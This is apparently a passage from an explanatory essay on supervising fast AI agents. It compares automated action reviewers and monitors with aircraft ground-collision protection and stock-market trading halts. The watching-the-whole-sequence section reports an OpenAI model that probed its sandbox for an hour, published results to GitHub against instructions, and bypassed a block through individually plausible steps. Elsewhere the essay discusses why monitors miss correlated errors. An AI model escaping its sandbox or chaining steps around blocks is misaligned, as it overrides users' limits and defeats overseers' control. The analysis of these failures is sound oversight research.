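An envelope covers routine work, but an agent sometimes has a good reason to leave it. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks the user before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a mode in which a second agent answers these requests. Sessions then stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it gets. If it refuses one, Codex has to find a safer way or ask the user. OpenAI notes that the reviewer replaces the person but doesn't widen what Codex may do.

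Anthropic's equivalent for Claude Code, called auto mode, uses classifiers, which are models that sort actions into those to allow and those to stop. Anthropic had kept a log of cases in which its agents took more initiative than the user wanted, such as deleting code branches after misreading an instruction. When the company introduced the mode in March 2026, it published three test results, as reported in BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*:

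| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real requests from inside the company | Wrongly stopped 0.4% |
| 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Missed 5.7% |

With only 52 cases, the true rate behind the 17% could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic doesn't recommend the mode when users need zero risk.

In a later comparison, which the website Hyrax reports from Anthropic's data, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, and the classifier's stayed the same. This is more direct evidence of approval fatigue than the company's usage data. However, the figures come from Anthropic, which makes the classifier, and people may be more careful with their own files than testers are.

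### Watching the whole sequence

Approving actions one at a time fails when each looks acceptable but their combined effect is one the user would have refused. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes such failures in a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on GitHub, following the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on. Another time, it bypassed a block through a series of individually plausible steps.

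OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that examines the whole session as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing the user's limits, it can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions.

To test the safeguards, staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff rated all the ones it missed as low severity. OpenAI gives no percentages, and the model didn't necessarily attempt the same actions again. One missed action was a command to end every process the model was permitted to end on a machine. Its low severity was partly luck, because the command timed out before taking effect.

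OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access. The same day, it linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. The two statements don't conflict, because the first covered the internal use of one model and the intrusion came out of a security test. But a monitor protects only the places where it is installed. OpenAI accepts that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and it wants to combine testing with limited release, monitoring and the ability to pause.

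### Does an open-ended task have a boundary?

Auto GCAS works because the terrain is fixed and mapped, and engineers know how tightly an F-16 can pull up. An agent that writes to a company's customers has no comparable map of what to avoid. Even for vehicles, run-time assurance has mostly dealt with dangers such as collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which makes this observation, extends the method to check whether a high-level command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission. The check covers the remaining checkpoints, the areas the vehicle must avoid and its remaining budget, all of which a computer can measure.

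A crude boundary can still be useful. The F-22's version of Auto GCAS uses a minimum altitude that the pilot sets, rather than following the terrain. A spending limit works much like this for an agent, but it would not have helped with the staff meeting that turned into a video link, because every change was within budget. A monitor could catch such a change only by comparing the plan with the original request, and judging whether a video link is a meeting takes understanding that engineers can't verify in advance.

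### Shared blind spots

Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" In Simplex, the usual answer is to make the decision module and the backup simple enough to verify. A language model that reviews another language model is too complex to verify this way, and the two may make the same mistakes.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a formula from research on software faults. Let b be the probability that the agent makes a dangerous mistake in a given situation, and t the probability that the monitor misses it. Averaged over all situations,

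chance that a mistake gets through = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for the agent are also hard for the monitor. In this made-up example, one in ten actions takes place in an unfamiliar situation.

| Situation | Share of actions | Agent makes a mistake | Monitor misses it | Mistakes that get through, per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
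| Familiar | 90% | 1% | 10% | 9 |
| Unfamiliar | 10% | 20% | 70% | 140 |

The agent makes a mistake in 2.9% of its actions on average, and the monitor's miss rate, averaged across situations, is 16%. Multiplying the two gives 46 undetected mistakes per 10,000 actions, but the actual number is 149. Testers who planted errors evenly across situations would measure a 16% miss rate, while the monitor would miss 51% of the agent's own mistakes. Anthropic's synthetic data leaks may have the same weakness as planted errors, in which case the 5.7% figure is too low.

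Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured this effect across models that write, defend and test the same software. He cites related evidence, including a finding that the errors of different language models become more alike as the models improve. Buying the monitor from another company helps only partly, because most companies train on much the same public text. A different kind of check, such as a program that enforces a spending limit, helps more because it doesn't share a language model's blind spots. However, it covers only the faults it was written to catch.

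People also share blind spots. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ghanem adds that a person who sees the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check.

### Who supervises the monitors?

Automatic review changes what the person sees. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a classifier has the error rates from Anthropic's March tests. Out of 10,000 requests, it would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so five out of six alerts would be false. The person reviewing these alerts may learn to approve them without much thought, as the testers did with permission requests. They also see only about one request in 200, and so get less practice at judging them, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

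People consider some questions more carefully than others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of requests to carry out single actions. The difference may partly reflect how often plans need changing, but it suggests that people still exercise judgement when deciding what to do. If a monitor handled the single actions, users could focus on plans.

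The F-16's record is a weak guide here because its pilots keep their skills by flying the aircraft themselves, and Auto GCAS takes over for only a few seconds. Someone who supervises an AI agent through an automated monitor does neither the work nor most of the checking.

### Who sets the envelope?

Someone has to decide what the machine may do without asking. With Codex, companies and individual users can write the reviewer's policy. If too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises them to fix the sandbox first instead of teaching the reviewer to approve those actions. Narrow additions to the sandbox are safer than a lenient reviewer.

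Users set their own permission rules, and they don't always choose narrow ones. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking. In 5% of cases the rules allowed any command, and in another 43% they were almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. An F-16 pilot can also choose a smaller safety margin, but it is measured from a fixed limit, the ground.

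Ghanem leaves three functions to people: deciding what the machines should achieve and avoid, answering for the result, and stopping everything if the automatic checks can't be trusted. He says how much else they need to do depends on an action's consequences, whether it can be reversed, how urgent it is, how easy it is to verify, and whether an attacker might interfere. He doesn't think a person must be involved everywhere. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, automatic systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws under rules that prohibited human help.

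### Which conditions does an automatic supervisor restore?

An automatic supervisor mainly restores the fourth condition, which requires that the time to harm exceed the response time or that the harm be reversible. If a classifier stops a dangerous command before it runs, the person can take an hour to decide what to do. This works only for harm the classifier detects. For anything else, the person has as little time as before and may be less attentive.

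A pause also helps with the first condition, that the fast layer settles between interventions, because the person can examine work that has stopped changing. The third condition is that trouble develops slowly. An envelope with daily limits can slow trouble down, but a monitor doesn't.

The second condition, that only the slow layer changes the target, is much harder to restore. An envelope can rule out some subgoals, but the agent still chooses among the rest at its own speed. Hobbs and colleagues describe drone designs with a monitor at every layer, including one that checks whether the mission planner's assignments are safe, but safe assignments can still serve the wrong purpose.

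Automatic review may even cause additional changes of target that the person doesn't see. When a reviewer refuses an agent's request, the agent looks for another way to reach its goal and may adopt a new subgoal within seconds. The person may not discover this until the next check-in. By contrast, after Auto GCAS pulls an F-16 out of a dive, the pilot resumes the mission with the same aim.

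## Should machines be made to wait for people?

An automatic supervisor keeps up with a fast machine on a person's behalf. The other approach is to slow the machine, or stop it at set points, until people catch up. US stock exchanges have done this since 1988.

### How a trading halt works

In October 1987 US share prices fell by more than 20% in a day. The exchanges responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading in every stock at once. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, gives the current thresholds, measured from the previous day's close of the S&P 500 share index. Falls of 7% and 13% each stop trading for 15 minutes, unless they happen at or after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

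A separate rule allows each stock to trade only within a band around its average price over the last five minutes. With a 5% band, a share that has averaged $100 can't trade below $95 or above $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

Trading programs react in far less than a second, but investors need time to find out why prices are falling and decide whether to sell. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, explains in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that regulators wanted people to use the pause in trading to gather information instead of trading in a panic. The pause has to be long enough for that. The exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, which protects slower computers from faster ones but is too short to help a person.

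*Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the SEC order that made the present rules permanent, describes how the halts changed. Under the 1988 rules, the first halt lasted an hour and the second two hours. The SEC allowed shorter halts in 1996 and again in 2012. It also lowered the thresholds in 2012 because the market had dropped 9% in the 2010 "flash crash" and recovered without reaching the 10% drop that would have triggered a halt.

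The market first hit the new 7% threshold on 9 March 2020, and again on 12, 16 and 18 March. Each time, exchanges and regulators opened a joint phone call before the halt and stayed on it until every stock had reopened. The exchanges halted more than 9,000 stocks. All S&P 500 stocks were trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end, so their pause lasted up to half an hour.

### Do halts calm markets?

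The New York Stock Exchange concluded that the 2020 trading halts had calmed the market. The SEC found the evidence for this "not conclusive", though it saw no sign that the halts had done harm.

The main worry is that the prospect of a halt makes people sell sooner. An investor who fears being unable to sell for 15 minutes sells now, which pushes the price closer to the threshold and gives others a reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compared a model market with a threshold to one without, and found that the threshold made prices more volatile as they approached it. Data on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 showed the same pattern. However, the threshold existed throughout those years, so the data can't show how volatile the same days would have been without it.

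Other research on March 2020 found no magnet effect. According to *Circuit breakers and market quality*, on the website of the exchanges' own federation, traders held back just before the halts, and afterwards prices were steadier and trading was cheaper. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more volatile prices right after reopening, but also more buying of the stocks that had fallen furthest. The New York Stock Exchange, quoted by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, said the market stayed near 7% down for most of the day on three of the four days with halts. On 16 March it fell almost twice as far.

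Four halts in ten days are too few to settle the question. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, found researchers still divided after three decades.

China's trading halts are the clearest failure. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt when prices fell 5% and closed the market for the day when they fell 7%. On the fourth day, prices fell through both thresholds within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator soon abolished the scheme. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts slowed the market in finding a price and increased volatility. Chen thinks thresholds should be wider in markets where prices normally move a lot. He also thinks regulators should look for signs that trading itself is breaking down, instead of relying only on the fall in price.

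The same problem can arise wherever people know when a stop is coming. If a company freezes its software every Friday, staff will hurry changes through on Thursday.

### What the law asks for

Nuclear regulators set times that a plant must allow before it relies on an operator. The main rules on AI and autonomous weapons require that a person be able to intervene, but do not specify how much time the person must have.

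Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can understand their output, override it and stop the system in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anybody acts on it. This makes the machine wait, though not for any set time. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

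The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) comes closer to a time limit. A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request the operator's input. The operator of an "operator-supervised" weapon must be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This restates the fourth condition for supervisory control, but each weapon's designers must work out how many seconds that allows. The Arms Control Association criticises the directive for not defining the "appropriate levels of human judgment" it requires.

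US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It waives this for supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects such as missiles and not people. A missile flying just above the sea at 300 metres a second may appear on a ship's radar 27 kilometres away, 90 seconds before it hits. The operator must be able to stop the defensive system, but it can fire without the operator's approval. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons.

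In debates about such weapons, campaigners and diplomats often call for "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, cite a definition of this as the ability to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes". The definition does not specify what timeframes are adequate, and the concept is not yet part of international humanitarian law.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate stock markets, published a toolkit for supervising AI on 25 May 2026. It covers AI agents as well as older systems, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026). The extract for inspectors, *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026), describes its tools as non-binding and non-prescriptive, so it can't require a response time. ipushpull's *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for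 regulated trading firms*, a software vendor's account, lists four levels of human oversight, from a person who decides everything to an AI that acts without real-time review. Like the older scales, these levels set no times. IOSCO surveyed the regulators and found that few can watch in real time themselves.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, considers it impractical for people to monitor AI agents' decisions in real time as use of them grows. Its consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), warns that the risks from agents "can materialise at great speed", as quoted in TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*.

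### Slowing agents and slowing AI development

Mitchell and Ghosh, who later argued that agents wear down their overseers, wrote *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) with Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli. The four argue that the risks to people grow as people give up more control. They object to agents that can write and run their own code without human limits, and they see more promise in agents that leave people some control.

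One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when US warning computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews prepared to take off, but officers checked the warning against other systems and found it was wrong. Soviet missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, which left time for the check. The example is a strong argument for making a nuclear launch wait for people, but a weaker argument against letting an agent run unattended on a task where somebody can undo every mistake.

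The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) and the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, call for slower AI development, which is different from slowing a system that is already running. If companies released new models less often, researchers and lawmakers would have more time to respond to each one, but an agent would still act as fast as before. Making an agent wait for approval would not delay the next model.

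Slower development would mainly help the slowest parts of the system, such as legislation. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the earlier of the new dates for Article 14 is 40 months later. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the length of tasks that agents can do would double about nine times in that time.

Amodei proposes outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination of the pace across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but it can't coordinate a slower pace by itself.

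### What waiting costs

Suppose an agent takes an hour to do a job, and a person reviews the work at four points for ten minutes each. The table shows what happens as the agent gets faster.

| Agent's speed | Agent's work | Human review | Total | Share spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 60 min | 40 min | 100 min | 40% |
| 10 times faster | 6 min | 40 min | 46 min | 87% |
| 100 times faster | 0.6 min | 40 min | 40.6 min | 99% |

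An agent that works ten times faster finishes the job only about twice as fast, because it still has to wait for people to review its work. Every improvement in the agent therefore increases the pressure to drop the reviews, even if they are as useful as before. By one account, agents at Anthropic already spend about 80% of their session time waiting for people.

Slowing the agent to a speed a person can follow would be even less efficient. If the agent writes 3,000 words a minute and its supervisor reads 240, it would have to run at about a twelfth of its speed, and the supervisor could do nothing else.

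Requiring approval only for actions that nobody can undo takes much less time than requiring it for every action. If an agent makes 250 tool calls a day and each approval takes 15 minutes, approving every call would take 62.5 hours. At the rate in Anthropic's usage data, about two of those calls would be irreversible, and approving only those would take half an hour. This saving depends on the agent or its software recognising those two calls.

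Competitors who don't wait are a harder problem. Trading halts work partly because all the exchanges stop together. In March 2020 the futures markets had a 5% limit and the stock market a 7% limit, and a task force had them align the two. A shop that takes an hour to approve each price change has no such agreement with a competitor whose software reacts in seconds. This is a reason for common rules, but somebody has to enforce them across companies and countries.

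In some tasks, waiting for a person is dangerous. At their average pace, the agents that broke into Hugging Face could have taken about 40 more actions while defenders waited 15 minutes for permission to respond. IOSCO warned when it published its toolkit that AI may increase the speed and scale of such attacks. A company can let its defence software disconnect a machine immediately, since staff can reconnect it later, but require a person's approval before the software wipes the machine.

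### When does a pause help?

A machine can wait for a person only if it has a safe state to pause in. Shares don't change hands during a trading halt, and the Mars rover can stand still for days. But an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and an agent can't safely stop halfway through moving a company's records unless it has copied them all first. Even a trading halt can harm an investor who has to raise cash that afternoon and can't sell.

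A pause also helps only if someone can use the time. Knight Capital's staff were already searching for the fault, so a pause would have let them continue without losing more money on new orders. Someone who has approved 200 requests that day without reading them gains nothing from another 15 minutes. A reviewer who hasn't followed the work may need longer than that to catch up, like the plant operators Bainbridge described, who came in before their shifts to get a feel for what the process was doing.

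The time of day also matters, because a trading pause at three in the morning would give far fewer people time to respond than one at noon. A price band can still limit prices at that hour. In August 2026 the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved temporary price bands for overnight trading. They apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., according to PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings* (2026).

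Designers also have to decide what happens if nobody has responded when the pause ends. After a 7% fall halts trading, the exchanges reopen whether or not anybody understands why prices fell. This suits a market because a long closure is itself harmful. For an agent about to delete customer records, it is safer to stay stopped until somebody answers, even if that takes all night.

*Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, in The Asian Banker, describes a bank that makes its AI wait for people at a good point. The AI agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud, and the bank's fraud team approves each new rule before it goes live. The agent has helped to write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the system contributed to a fall of more than 20% in fraud losses. Once a rule is live, it can check payments without waiting for anyone. Because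 people control changes to the rules, the system meets the condition that only the slow layer changes the target. Existing rules keep working while a proposed rule waits for approval.
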